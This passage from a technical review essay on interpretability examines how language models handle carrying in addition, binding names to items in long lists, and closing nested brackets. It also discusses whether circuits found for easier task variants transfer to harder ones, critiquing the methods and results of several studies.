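It is less clear whether carrying uses other components. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues took the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 and 5 produce a carry, and put them into 347 + 231 = 578. If those neurons also sent the carry, the answer should become 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the swap changed the units digit without adding the carry. They conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. But the tens neurons might equally compute the carry from the original digits, in which case changing the units neurons would not affect it.

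*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) studied three-digit sums using probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable from a model's internal values. Carries in the units, tens and hundreds all became readable from about layer 14 and were almost perfectly readable by layer 19. This timing hints that the model does not work through the columns from right to left, layer by layer, since it would then be expected to settle the units first.

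The clearest case of separate components comes from a small transformer trained only on five-digit addition. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that the model uses different attention heads to add the digits in a column and to apply a carry from the previous column. However, the researchers chose the number of heads that separated these jobs most clearly, and a model trained only on addition may be organised differently from a general language model.

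In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to change carries directly in a general model. He tested versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of its training on sums of two, four and six digits. Probes could read the carries from the model's internal values. He then swapped those values between sums with opposite carries, choosing sums in which the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. One method, which learns which part of the internal values to swap, produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases at the earliest stage and 12.5% at the last. Plain activation patching never produced it. The swaps may have usually failed because the information is spread over several places, or because they targeted the wrong ones. Dalton knows of no study that has found a representation which changes a digit, updates the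 resulting carry correctly and leaves the rest of the sum alone.

If carries do have their own components, short and long sums could look different because of carrying rather than length. About one in four random two-digit sums involves no carry, compared with fewer than one in a hundred eight-digit sums. Sun mentions splitting sums by whether they need a carry, but his addition experiments split them only by the number of digits. Comparing short and long sums with the same share of carrying columns would separate the effect of carrying from the effect of length.

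## Keeping track of more names and objects

A task based on a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" gets harder with more people. With twenty people, the question "Who loves pie?" follows the same rule and still has a one-word answer. Short and long lists are therefore easier to compare than short and long sums, because a longer sum usually has a longer answer. The model has to keep track of which food goes with each name. Researchers call this binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that models look up the answer in three ways at once, and that the balance between the three changes as the list grows.

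### Two or three pairs

Earlier work on short lists mostly suggested that models use one method. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told LLaMA-30B, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that the model attaches a tag, called a binding ID, to every name and country, so that Alice and France share one tag and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would find the country with Bob's tag.

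They tested this by patching between contexts. Suppose another context begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Greece. If the internal values at "Greece" replace those at "France", the model should now place Alice in Athens. Patches of this kind worked as predicted. The values at "Greece" came from a sentence about Carol, so a model that looked for a country stored with the name "Alice" would have found nothing. The tag works because Greece and France each belong to the first pair in their context.

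Feng and Steinhardt also directly swapped the tags of the two countries, using the average difference between the internal values of first and second items. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they swapped the tags of the names as well, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

The tags, called binding IDs, record order in the list rather than distance in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position codes to make the two names appear to have swapped places, its answers hardly changed. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from two families, but also describe a question-answering task in which models use another method. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the studies that had tried lists of seven found that order predicted the model's behaviour poorly.

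### Three ways to look up an item

Take the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could find "tea":

- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth group and fetches the drink or food from the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the item that the list links to the name "Tim".
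- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" itself, which an earlier step has already retrieved.

Some questions need the reflexive mechanism because attention only carries information forward through the text. In "Tim loves tea", information about tea can't reach the position of "Tim", which comes earlier. So if the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't find Tim by searching for a name that carries a copy of "tea". Instead, a pointer to Tim travels forward to "tea" in the list, from there to "tea" in the question, and then to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to find "Tim".

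In an ordinary run, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired the Tim prompt with another one: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They ran the model on this Ann prompt and saved the residual stream at the last position, in the layer just before the model fetches the answer. Then they put the saved vector into the run on the Tim prompt. The vector tells the later layers what to look for, and those layers now have to look for it in the Tim prompt's list. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

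| Mechanism | What the saved vector carries | Answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group, since Ann comes second in the Ann prompt | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

None of these is "tea", the answer without patching, so the model's output shows which signal it followed.

The effect of a patch depends on the layer. In Gemma-2-2b-it, the instruction-tuned version of the model used in both of Sun's addition studies, the last position held this lookup information in layers 16 to 18. Patching a later layer just transferred the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore located the last layer before retrieval separately in each model.

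### Lists of twenty

The main experiments used lists of 20 groups. In most of the tasks, each group had three members, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and any of the three could be the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of the smaller models on all ten. The pattern was much the same across models and tasks.

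When the positional signal pointed to the first or last group, the model almost always answered with the item from that group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, the model gave exactly that item only about 20% of the time, and the lexical and reflexive signals had much more influence. The reflexive signal dominated when the question asked for the first member of a group, and the lexical signal dominated when it asked for the last. Both contributed when it asked for the middle member. This fits the direction of attention, since the first member cannot carry information about later members.

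Some answers matched none of the three predictions. They clustered around the group that the positional signal pointed to, so if the signal pointed to group ten, the model might answer with the item from group nine or eleven. Position therefore influenced more than 20% of answers, but imprecisely.

The 20% also comes from a conflict that the experimenters created, so it measures how often the model follows position when the signals disagree, not how often it relies on position to answer an ordinary question. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave the item that both signals indicated. Without patching, Gemma-2-2b-it reached 98% accuracy in one of their experiments, which suggests that these lists, though designed to be harder, don't reduce its accuracy much.

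They then tried to predict the model's output from the three signals. If the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to groups p, l and r, the score of the item in group i is

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × [i = l] + w_ref(r) × [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on group p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. So the positional signal raises the scores of group p and the groups near it, while the lexical and reflexive signals each raise the score of a single item.

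With 20 possible values for each of p, l and r, there are 8,000 combinations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 patches for each combination and averaged the model's output probabilities. They then fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on half of the rest. On Gemma-2-2b-it and the music task, the predicted and actual distributions had an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. For Qwen2.5-7b-it and a second task, the scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.95.

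This is the "95% agreement" in the paper's abstract, and it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. A guess that gives every item the same probability already scores 0.50 on this scale. A formula with only a sharp positional signal scored lower, at 0.44, because it put all its probability on one item and was often wrong. Removing the positional part of the full formula lowered its score to about 0.67, and replacing the bell curve with a single spike lowered it to about 0.85. So position still matters in long lists, and the blurring of the positional signal is a real part of the model's behaviour.

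### More items or more text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on two models, using lists of every length from 3 to 20 groups. Position worked well at both ends of the list at every length, but it became less effective in the middle as the lists got longer.

The model's internal values suggest why. The researchers trained classifiers to read a group's number from these values in lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The first and last groups were easy to distinguish, but the middle groups overlapped, especially in longer lists. If the model hardly distinguishes group ten from group eleven, a lookup by group number will often retrieve a neighbouring group instead.

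Lists with more groups also contain more words, so text length could be the cause. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler such as "this is a known fact" until they were as long as the lists of 20. The padded lists still behaved much more like unpadded lists with the same number of groups than like the lists of 20, so the number of groups was the main cause.

That result only covers short lists to lists of 20. In another experiment, the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, for a total of about 10,000. The pattern held when the text became ten times longer, but with more filler the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. At the longest setting, position information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Longer lists, by contrast, make the lexical signal more influential.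 Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the weaker lexical signal and more diffuse positional signal may together explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

### Why this is a change of balance

The evidence points to mechanisms that run in parallel, rather than a model that switches away from looking up items by position once the list becomes too long. In separate tests, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the name or the item that the patched signal was supposed to find with one that did not occur in the Tim prompt's list. The lexical or reflexive signal then had no match, and the model's answers followed the positional signal, scattering around the group it indicated. So the positional mechanism still worked in the middle of the list, though not very accurately.

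The fitted formula shows how the balance between signals can shift without a switch between mechanisms. Its single weight for position, w_pos, is the same along the whole list, but the width of the bell curve, σ, changes. The curve's peak height is about 0.40/σ, so it falls from 0.40 to 0.10 when σ grows from 1 to 4. The lexical and reflexive signals stay sharp and can therefore outweigh the positional one.

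Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensate for the noisy positional one, but the fitted weights give no sign that the model detects the noise and brings in a substitute. For questions about the middle member of a group, the lexical and reflexive weights did not peak where the positional mechanism was least reliable. They were lower at the start of the list, flat through the middle and higher at the end.

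GPT-2 small combines name and position signals in the IOI task in much the same way. In both cases, a signal's influence can change while the model keeps combining the same kinds of information.

It is less clear whether the same components are involved. The patches replaced the entire residual stream at the last position, so they show what kinds of information the model uses but not which attention heads use it. Experiments that blocked attention provide limited evidence. When the answer was the first member of its group, the researchers stopped the key word in the question from attending to the same word in the list, and to the token after it, in layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer was the middle member, they blocked the key word from attending to any of the listed items in any layer, and accuracy was still 90%. The reflexive mechanism therefore requires an early lookup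 in the list, while the lexical mechanism can work from the question alone.

The drop to 6% also suggests that the mechanisms share some components. If the positional signal had a separate route, the model should still have answered questions about the first and last groups correctly. The group number probably travels through the same connection as the reflexive pointer. Comparing the circuits for the first and eighth items in a list is a more direct way to test whether the components differ.

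### Is the pointer just the answer?

The original experiment leaves open whether there is a separate reflexive mechanism. Such a mechanism would lead the model to answer "pie" after patching, but "pie" is also the correct answer to the Ann prompt, so the patch might simply have copied a finished answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues responded by changing "pie" to "cod" in the Ann prompt. The word "cod" does not occur in the Tim prompt, so the model could not use a pointer to retrieve it there, but would still answer "cod" if the patch carried the finished answer. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched at the usual layer, but did when they patched one layer later. The later patch is an important control because it shows that the model doesn't just suppress words missing from the list.

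They also left the answer in the list but blocked the last position from attending to it. At the usual layer, the model could no longer produce the answer from the patched vector. One layer later, the model had already fetched the answer, so blocking made no difference.

These tests make it unlikely that the patch carried a finished answer. A check that suppresses missing words could in principle act only in the one layer between the two patches, but nothing in the results suggests this. However, the tests are compatible with another description of the pointer. To get a pointer to Tim from the question "Who loves tea?", the model first has to match "tea" in the question with "tea" in the list. The reflexive mechanism could therefore count as two-step word matching, and the lexical mechanism as the one-step version. On this view, the model has two basic methods, order and word matching, and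 the balance between them still shifts as the list grows.

### When the lookup fails

A longer list mostly tests whether a model can find one link among many. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested what happens when two links have to share one word, mainly using Qwen3-32B and lists of people and their traits. They found that the tokens describing one person also carry the previous person's trait, in a different form. For example, after "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe can read "tall" from the words about Bob.

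The model uses this extra copy only for some questions. In lists of six people, the researchers swapped internal values to change who was tall, then asked the model to name the tall character. Changing the values at a person's own words altered the answer, but changing the copy at the next person's words did not. For the question "Who came after Alice?", changing the values at the next person's words affected the answer. So the type of question can determine which information the model uses, even when the list stays the same length.

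Most models struggled when a sentence required two links at once, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at working out who prepares what, and much larger open models also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle such sentences. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these two models have developed better binding strategies, but didn't examine the internals of either. The mechanisms that researchers have found in open models may therefore not fully describe how stronger models keep track of names and objects.

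### The same stages in many tasks

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) used a similar patch to study retrieval more broadly. They built ORION, a collection of 15 sets of prompts covering six kinds of retrieval, including question answering, translation and reading code. Every prompt combines a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as naming the city in the story.

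Researchers took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt that asked for the city in one story and patched it into a run on a second story with a different question. In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, patching before layer 13 had no effect, and patching after layer 27 made the model give the city from the first story. Patching around layers 15 and 16 made it name the city in the second story, as reliably as if the second prompt had asked for it. The middle layers at the last position therefore hold the request, and the later layers carry it out.

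Variengien and Winsor found this effect in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, across 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The main exception was an abstract pattern-copying task in the larger models. The patch worked even when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after.

In the Ann and Tim example, a model that carried out the transferred request on the new list would answer "What does Ann love?" with "ale", as the lexical mechanism predicts. ORION's stories have one city and one main character, so the type of item is enough to identify the answer. With a list of 20 people and 20 drinks, the model has to specify one of many similar items, so group numbers and pointers become useful. The two studies are therefore compatible, because the order of the stages can stay the same while the information that specifies the item changes.

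The individual components varied much more than the stages. In Pythia-2.8b, some attention heads helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco. A question about another city relied on different heads, even though it was no harder. This was a preliminary case study of one model and one task, but it means that a difference in heads between an easy prompt and a hard one may have nothing to do with difficulty. Variengien and Winsor also excluded every model-task pair with an accuracy of 70% or less, so their results provide little evidence about retrieval that is hard for a model.

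### Closing brackets

In an ordinary list, the lookup signals all point to the same item. Some of the researchers behind *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery* had earlier studied a task in which a model's components disagree even without patching. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, gave seven models unfinished lines of code such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing brackets. The models' vocabularies have a single token for each run of one, two, three or four closing brackets, so the model has to choose the right one of these four tokens. The models differed greatly in how well they coped with more brackets:

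| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

To see what each component contributed, Rai and colleagues converted its output directly into scores for the four tokens. They called a mechanism sound if its component favoured the right token at least 70% of the time for more than one number of brackets. Few components met this standard. In GPT-2 XL, 4 of 1,200 attention heads did, and in CodeLlama, 7 of 1,024 did. One of the CodeLlama heads was almost always right for all four numbers of brackets and did better than the full model. It mainly attends to the first function name whose bracket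 is still open.

Most other components were reliable for at most one number of brackets, and many raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. For example, one neuron in CodeLlama raises the scores of both three and four closing brackets when the answer is four. Rai and colleagues argue that the models have a sound mechanism but fail because these faulty components outweigh it.

Rai and colleagues tested this by multiplying the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. They strengthened the same heads for every prompt, and accuracy on one and two brackets stayed nearly perfect. Heads that favoured long runs of brackets in every case would have caused errors on the short ones, so the strengthened heads must distinguish between the cases. Strengthening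 up to 60 heads was enough in every model except GPT-2 Small, which still failed on four brackets. Rai and colleagues caution that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the benefit.

More brackets therefore do seem to give faulty components more influence relative to accurate ones, at least in the models that this treatment repairs. Counts of accurate components show this shift less clearly. Most models had fewer accurate components for larger numbers of brackets, but GPT-2 XL had about 15 accurate heads for four brackets and about 8 for one, even though it scored 0% on four and 100% on one. A head that always favours four brackets would count as accurate on four, so these counts are weak evidence of whether the model can tell the cases apart.

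Circuit sizes are not a clearer guide. Rai and colleagues kept all the MLP blocks and counted how many attention heads a faithful circuit needed, counting a head separately at each text position. For one, two, three and four brackets, Pythia's circuits needed 6, 5, 146 and 157 heads, while CodeLlama's needed 31, 23, 5 and 152. GPT-2 XL's needed 10 for one bracket and 8,179 for two, although the model completed both tasks correctly every time. For models that never closed four brackets correctly, the method could not produce a circuit.

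The task may be harder because the answer token is rarer, rather than because there are more brackets. Each number of closing brackets has its own token, and the token for four is probably rarer in training text than the token for one. Components that favour common tokens would then work against the right answer more strongly as the number grows. A prompt such as "print(str(str(str(454))" would help separate the two explanations, because it opens four brackets but needs only two more to close them.

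## Testing the circuit from one variant on another

The patching experiments on lists show which kinds of information a model uses, but not whether the same components handle short and long lists. Running the circuit from one variant on the prompts of another can test this. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery* (Rai et al., May 2026, later revised) did so for 32 variants of four tasks. For most pairs of variants, the circuit transferred in only one direction, and for 7 of the 136 pairs it transferred in neither. Only one of those seven pairs compared an easier variant with a harder one.

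### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what can be concluded from a faithful circuit, using two tasks that have little in common. One was adding two numbers, as in "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, as in "The key is in box A, the cup is in box B. Box A contains the".

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses clearly different circuits for the two tasks. When the circuits contained 5% of the model's edges, the one from lists had a faithfulness of only about 0.06 on sums, and the one from sums scored close to zero on lists. Their edge overlap was 0.26. The researchers then ran the same search on 600 prompts, half sums and half lists, and found a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on lists. The list score is no worse than a dedicated circuit's, since a circuit from two-object lists alone scored 0.65 on such lists in the main experiment.

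The search averages each edge's score over all prompts. In an even mix of sums and lists, an edge that scores 10 on every sum and 0 on every list averages 5, far above the many edges that matter for neither task. A budget of 5% therefore has room for the important edges of both. In the first version of the paper, replacing just a tenth of the lists with sums raised the circuit's faithfulness on sums from 0.06 to 0.87. High faithfulness on a set of prompts therefore doesn't show that the model has one mechanism for all of them.

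### Thirty-two variants

For the main experiment, Rai and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied the prompts in what they call complexity, syntax and domain. Complexity means more people, objects or numbers, or a longer pattern to match. Syntax covers changes of wording and word order, and domain covers changes of subject matter, such as "Person X" instead of "Mary". These are the complexity variants:

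| Task | Simplest variant | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Two people, one of whom gives the other a drink | Three people, two of whom give the third a drink; or two people and an extra sentence about the recipient |
| Entity binding | Two objects in two boxes | Three to eight objects |
| Addition | 10 + 50 | 10 + 30 + 20 |
| Sequence completion | A repeated row of names, with the last one missing | Two similar rows, so the last name alone doesn't settle what comes next |

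In the harder sequences, "Sam" might be followed by "Tom" in one row and "Rachel" in the other. The model has to use the name one or two places before "Sam" to distinguish the two rows.

Not every model could do every task. GPT-2 was too inaccurate on entity binding. Only Llama did the sums, because it was the only one of the three models whose tokenizer represents most two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens. All the numbers and answers in the sums were single tokens, so harder sums did not have longer answers.

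For each variant, the researchers scored the edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 5%. They then ran every circuit on 200 test prompts from each related variant. To decide whether the circuit from variant i transfers to variant j, they calculated a shortfall:

shortfall(i → j) = f(circuit j, prompts j) − f(circuit i, prompts j)

Both scores come from the same prompts, so the comparison accounts for some variants being harder to explain than others. The first version of the paper instead compared a circuit's score on new prompts with its score on its own prompts, which can be misleading. For example, the faithfulness score of GPT-2's two-person IOI circuit falls from 0.73 on two-person prompts to 0.42 on three-person prompts, a drop of 0.31. But the three-person circuit scores only 0.56 on those three-person prompts, so the two-person circuit scores 0.14 lower than it.

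Some shortfall could be due to chance in the choice of test prompts. To estimate this, Rai and colleagues drew two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 test prompts and measured the difference in the score of the variant's own circuit between the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and called the 95th percentile of the differences the noise floor. A transfer fails only if its shortfall exceeds the floors of both variants. The median floor was 5.6 points, but floors ranged from 1.3 points for a type of sum to 21.9 for a type of list. The researchers dropped one pair with a floor of about 122 points because no result could have counted as a failure.

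The noise floor does not account for chance variation in the circuit search. A search on different prompts from the same variant would have returned a somewhat different circuit, and the procedure never repeats the search. This matters because the paper also reports that circuits from two halves of the same variant had an edge overlap of only 0.58. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that repeated searches are needed to tell whether a circuit is specialised or a chance result of the search.

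### 136 pairs

In 43 of the 136 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Rai and colleagues treat only the seven double failures as evidence that the model may use distinct mechanisms. By task, the pairs divide as follows:

| Task | Models | Pairs | Double failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 21 | 4 |
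| Entity binding | 2 | 101 | 3 |
| Addition | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Judging by the scores and noise floors in the appendix, all nine sequence-completion pairs transferred both ways, while at least 14 of the 21 IOI pairs transferred one way only. For the totals to add up, roughly two-thirds of the entity-binding pairs must also have transferred one way only.

Entity binding accounts for most of the pairs because it has the most variants. Seven list lengths make 21 pairs and eight positions in the list make 28, so testing two models on both gives 98. These pairs are far from independent, since one poor circuit can distort the results for several of them. Qwen's circuit for three-object lists scored only 0.41 on its own prompts. It fell well short on the other six list lengths, while the circuits from those lengths all matched or beat it on three objects. Six of the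 86 one-way results therefore come from a single weak circuit. The split of 43, 86 and 7 depends more on which variants were tested than on how often language models change mechanism.

Three of the four double failures in IOI, one in each model, came from replacing names with letter labels. All three double failures in entity binding involved the last object in a list of eight. In several of these seven cases, the failure in one direction was narrow. For example, Qwen's circuit for the eighth object fell short by 5.9 points on the fourth object, where the noise floor was 5.3.

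### The harder variants alone

In 61 of the pairs, the variants differ in complexity. Only one of these pairs, from Llama, failed in both directions. It compared three-person IOI prompts with two-person prompts that had an extra sentence, and neither is simply a harder version of the other. The shortfall in one direction was 6.4 points, against a floor of 4.7. So no pairing of a task's simplest variant with a harder one failed in both directions.

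Adding a third person to the IOI prompt gave the same one-way result in every model:

| Model | On three-person prompts: two-person circuit | On three-person prompts: three-person circuit | On two-person prompts: three-person circuit | On two-person prompts: two-person circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

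The gap was widest in Llama, which answered 100% of both kinds of prompt correctly. The two-person circuit therefore failed because it lacked something Llama uses on three-person prompts, not because those prompts were too hard for the model.

Sequence completion shows the reverse. From the simplest sequences to the hardest, accuracy fell from 100% to 81% for Llama and from 100% to 65% for GPT-2. Yet on every variant, the circuits from other variants worked about as well as the variant's own. On the hardest sequences, GPT-2's circuit for the simplest sequences scored 0.89, while the hardest sequences' own circuit scored 0.82. The models apparently used the same components on the harder sequences and made more mistakes.

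The results for longer lists mostly resembled those for IOI. The circuit from eight-object lists worked on all the shorter lists in both models. In Qwen, the circuit from two-object lists fell short by 23 to 38 points on lists of five or more. In Llama, that circuit's shortfall didn't grow steadily with list length. It ranged from 1 point on three objects to 27 on five, but was only 2 on six.

For Qwen, though, the longer lists were easier, judging by accuracy: it named the right object 68% of the time with two objects and 98% with five. Faithfulness scores also rise when the full model only weakly prefers the right answer, because the formula divides by that preference. This may be why the eight-object circuit scored 1.98 on two-object lists, meaning it preferred the right object almost twice as strongly as the full model did, measured from the baseline. The researchers' rule counts this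 as a successful transfer because it penalises only shortfalls, but a circuit that overshoots this much does not reproduce the model's behaviour well.

### What one-way transfer means

Rai and colleagues illustrate one-way transfer with addition. When they grouped prompts by how the model processed them, the circuit for three-number sums also covered two-number sums, but not vice versa. This makes intuitive sense, since 10 + 30 + 20 seems to require whatever 10 + 50 requires, plus a way to include a third number.

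The direct comparison of these two variants doesn't support this. Both circuits scored 0.93 on two-number sums and 0.90 on three-number sums, so they were interchangeable. Only the older gradient method showed a gap, of 8 points. The two circuits had an edge overlap of just 0.36, lower than six of the seven pairs that failed in both directions. The two- and three-person versions of IOI are stronger evidence of one-way transfer.

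That result could mean that the harder variant's circuit contains the easier one's. The model would have a core mechanism for finding the name that isn't repeated, and would add some components when it has to rule out two names instead of one. An explanation of how it solves the easy prompts would then still apply to the hard ones, but it would leave out the added components.

Alternatively, the two circuits may only partly overlap. Each variant may have its own components, and the three-person circuit may happen to include enough of a second mechanism to also work on two-person prompts. An explanation of how the model solves the easy prompts could then describe steps that it doesn't use on the hard ones.

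Comparing the circuits' edges isn't enough to show whether the model uses different mechanisms for the two variants. Each circuit has exactly 5% of the model's edges, so neither can be a smaller part of the other. In Llama, the two IOI circuits have an overlap of about 0.5, so about a third of the two-person circuit's edges are missing from the three-person circuit. Those edges may be unimportant ones included only to reach 5%, or they may belong to a separate mechanism.

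Running the shared edges alone would help to distinguish the two readings. If the harder circuit contains the easier one, the shared edges should be enough for two-person prompts. Adding the edges found only in the three-person circuit should make the two-person circuit work on three-person prompts, while adding the same number of other edges should not. Removing those extra edges from the three-person circuit should do little harm on two-person prompts. If the circuits merely overlap, the shared edges should fail on both variants, because each variant needs some edges of its own. Rai and colleagues report no such tests.

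Another possible explanation is that one of the circuits is simply better, and so transfers to more variants whatever their difficulty. The search doesn't always find the best circuit, even for the prompts it runs on. GPT-2's circuit for three-person IOI prompts scored 0.56 on those prompts, below the 0.68 scored by its circuit for IOI prompts that mention the giver first.

A circuit can transfer in only one direction even between variants that are equally hard. GPT-2's accuracy is about 99% whether the prompt starts with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". But the circuit for one order worked on both, while the circuit for the other fell 33 points short when tested on the opposite order.

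Circuits also don't always transfer from harder prompts to easier ones. Adding a sentence about the recipient cut GPT-2's accuracy from about 99% to 68%. The circuit from the ordinary prompts worked on the prompts with the extra sentence, but the circuit from the prompts with the extra sentence fell short on the ordinary ones. Llama showed the opposite pattern. If circuits for harder prompts regularly contained the circuits for easier ones, transfer should have worked in the same direction in both models.

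### From the first object to the eighth

The largest shortfalls came from changing which object in a list the question asks about. Rai and colleagues class this as a change in syntax because every list had eight objects, so the size of the task stays the same. Position could still affect the mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models can pick out the first and last items by their place in a list much more reliably than the middle ones.

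In Qwen, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness score of 0.80 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, where the eighth object's own circuit scored 0.93. Most of the drop came between the seventh and eighth objects, as the first object's circuit still scored 0.68 on the seventh. Qwen therefore seems to find the first seven objects in much the same way but rely on something different for the eighth.

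In the opposite direction, the eighth object's circuit scored 1.22 on the first object, so transfer again failed in only one direction. The separation is clearer in Llama, where the first object's circuit scored 0.52 on the eighth object, compared with 0.91 for the eighth object's own circuit. The eighth object's circuit scored 0.79 on the first object, compared with 0.97 for the first object's own circuit. These two circuits had an overlap of 0.45, so they still shared more than half of their edges.

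Accuracy was nearly the same along the whole list, between 96% and 100% in both models at the three positions that the paper reports. A model can therefore use different components for one question than for another that is no harder, so when a circuit from short lists fails on long ones, difficulty may not be the reason. In a two-object list, the object in question is always first or last, but in a list of eight it can be in the middle. Someone who compares the two lengths without controlling for position changes both length and position.

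### Other methods and other circuit sizes

Nearly all of these results depend on EAP-IG. The older gradient method, EAP, produced circuits too poor to compare in several cases, and 17 of its 59 circuits scored below 0.3 on their own prompts. Exact edge patching required too much compute for the two larger models, so Rai and colleagues used it only for IOI in GPT-2.

That one check, which used exact patching, supports the main IOI result. The three-person circuit scored 0.95 on two-person prompts, about the same as the native circuit's 0.94. The two-person circuit scored 0.77 on three-person prompts, where the native circuit scored 1.06. But the circuits for prompts with and without the extra sentence about the recipient were interchangeable, although EAP-IG had found a one-way failure of 18 points between them. At least some of the 86 one-way results may therefore depend on the method used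 to find the circuits.

The verdicts also apply to only one circuit size, 5% of the edges, although the researchers measured faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100%. At 100%, every circuit is the whole model, so transfer is perfect by definition. A two-person circuit that fails at 5% might succeed at 10%, because the larger circuit could include edges that matter little for two people but a lot for three. In that case, the model would be using the same edges for both tasks but relying on them to different degrees, and the 5% cutoff would make this look like a change of components.

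The way the researchers corrupted the prompts could also contribute. They replaced one name near the end of two-person prompts, but two names in three-person prompts. The search on three-person prompts therefore traced a larger change, which may be why it found a broader circuit. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

### Sorting prompts by the edges they use

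In all these comparisons, a person chose the groups of prompts. Rai and colleagues propose a method that instead groups prompts by how the model processes them. For each prompt, it scores every edge and keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. In Llama, these sets can draw on about a million edges. The method compresses each prompt's set to 20 numbers and groups prompts with similar numbers. It then looks for a separate circuit for each group.

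On mixtures of about 1,000 prompts from several tasks, the method formed 7 groups in GPT-2, 7 in Qwen and 11 in Llama. Every group contained prompts from only one task, although the method did not use the task labels. Each group's circuit also tended to work on that group's kind of prompt and fail on the others.

The researchers compared this with random partitions of the same prompts into groups of the same sizes. For each test prompt, they counted only the best score from any of the circuits. On GPT-2, the circuits from sorted groups averaged 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a single circuit found on the whole mixture. But circuits from random groups also did much better than the single circuit, and sometimes about as well as those from sorted groups. Picking the best of several circuits after seeing the results raises the score even if the groups are meaningless. Unlike the circuits from sorted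 groups, those from random groups worked about equally well on all kinds of prompt.

The method worked less well within a single task. When it chose the number of groups itself, it typically made ten, even though there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore gave it the number of variants. It then grouped three-person IOI prompts separately in all three models, and in Llama it separated two-number from three-number sums perfectly. For lists of eight objects, it separated out questions about the first object and mostly those about the last, but mixed together questions about the middle ones. The grouping was only loosely related to list length.

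In two cases, its groups looked random. Each group had a similar mix of Qwen's sequence prompts from all three difficulties, as one might expect from circuits that all transferred to one another. In both models, entity-binding prompts that separated the objects with commas were also evenly mixed with those that used full stops.

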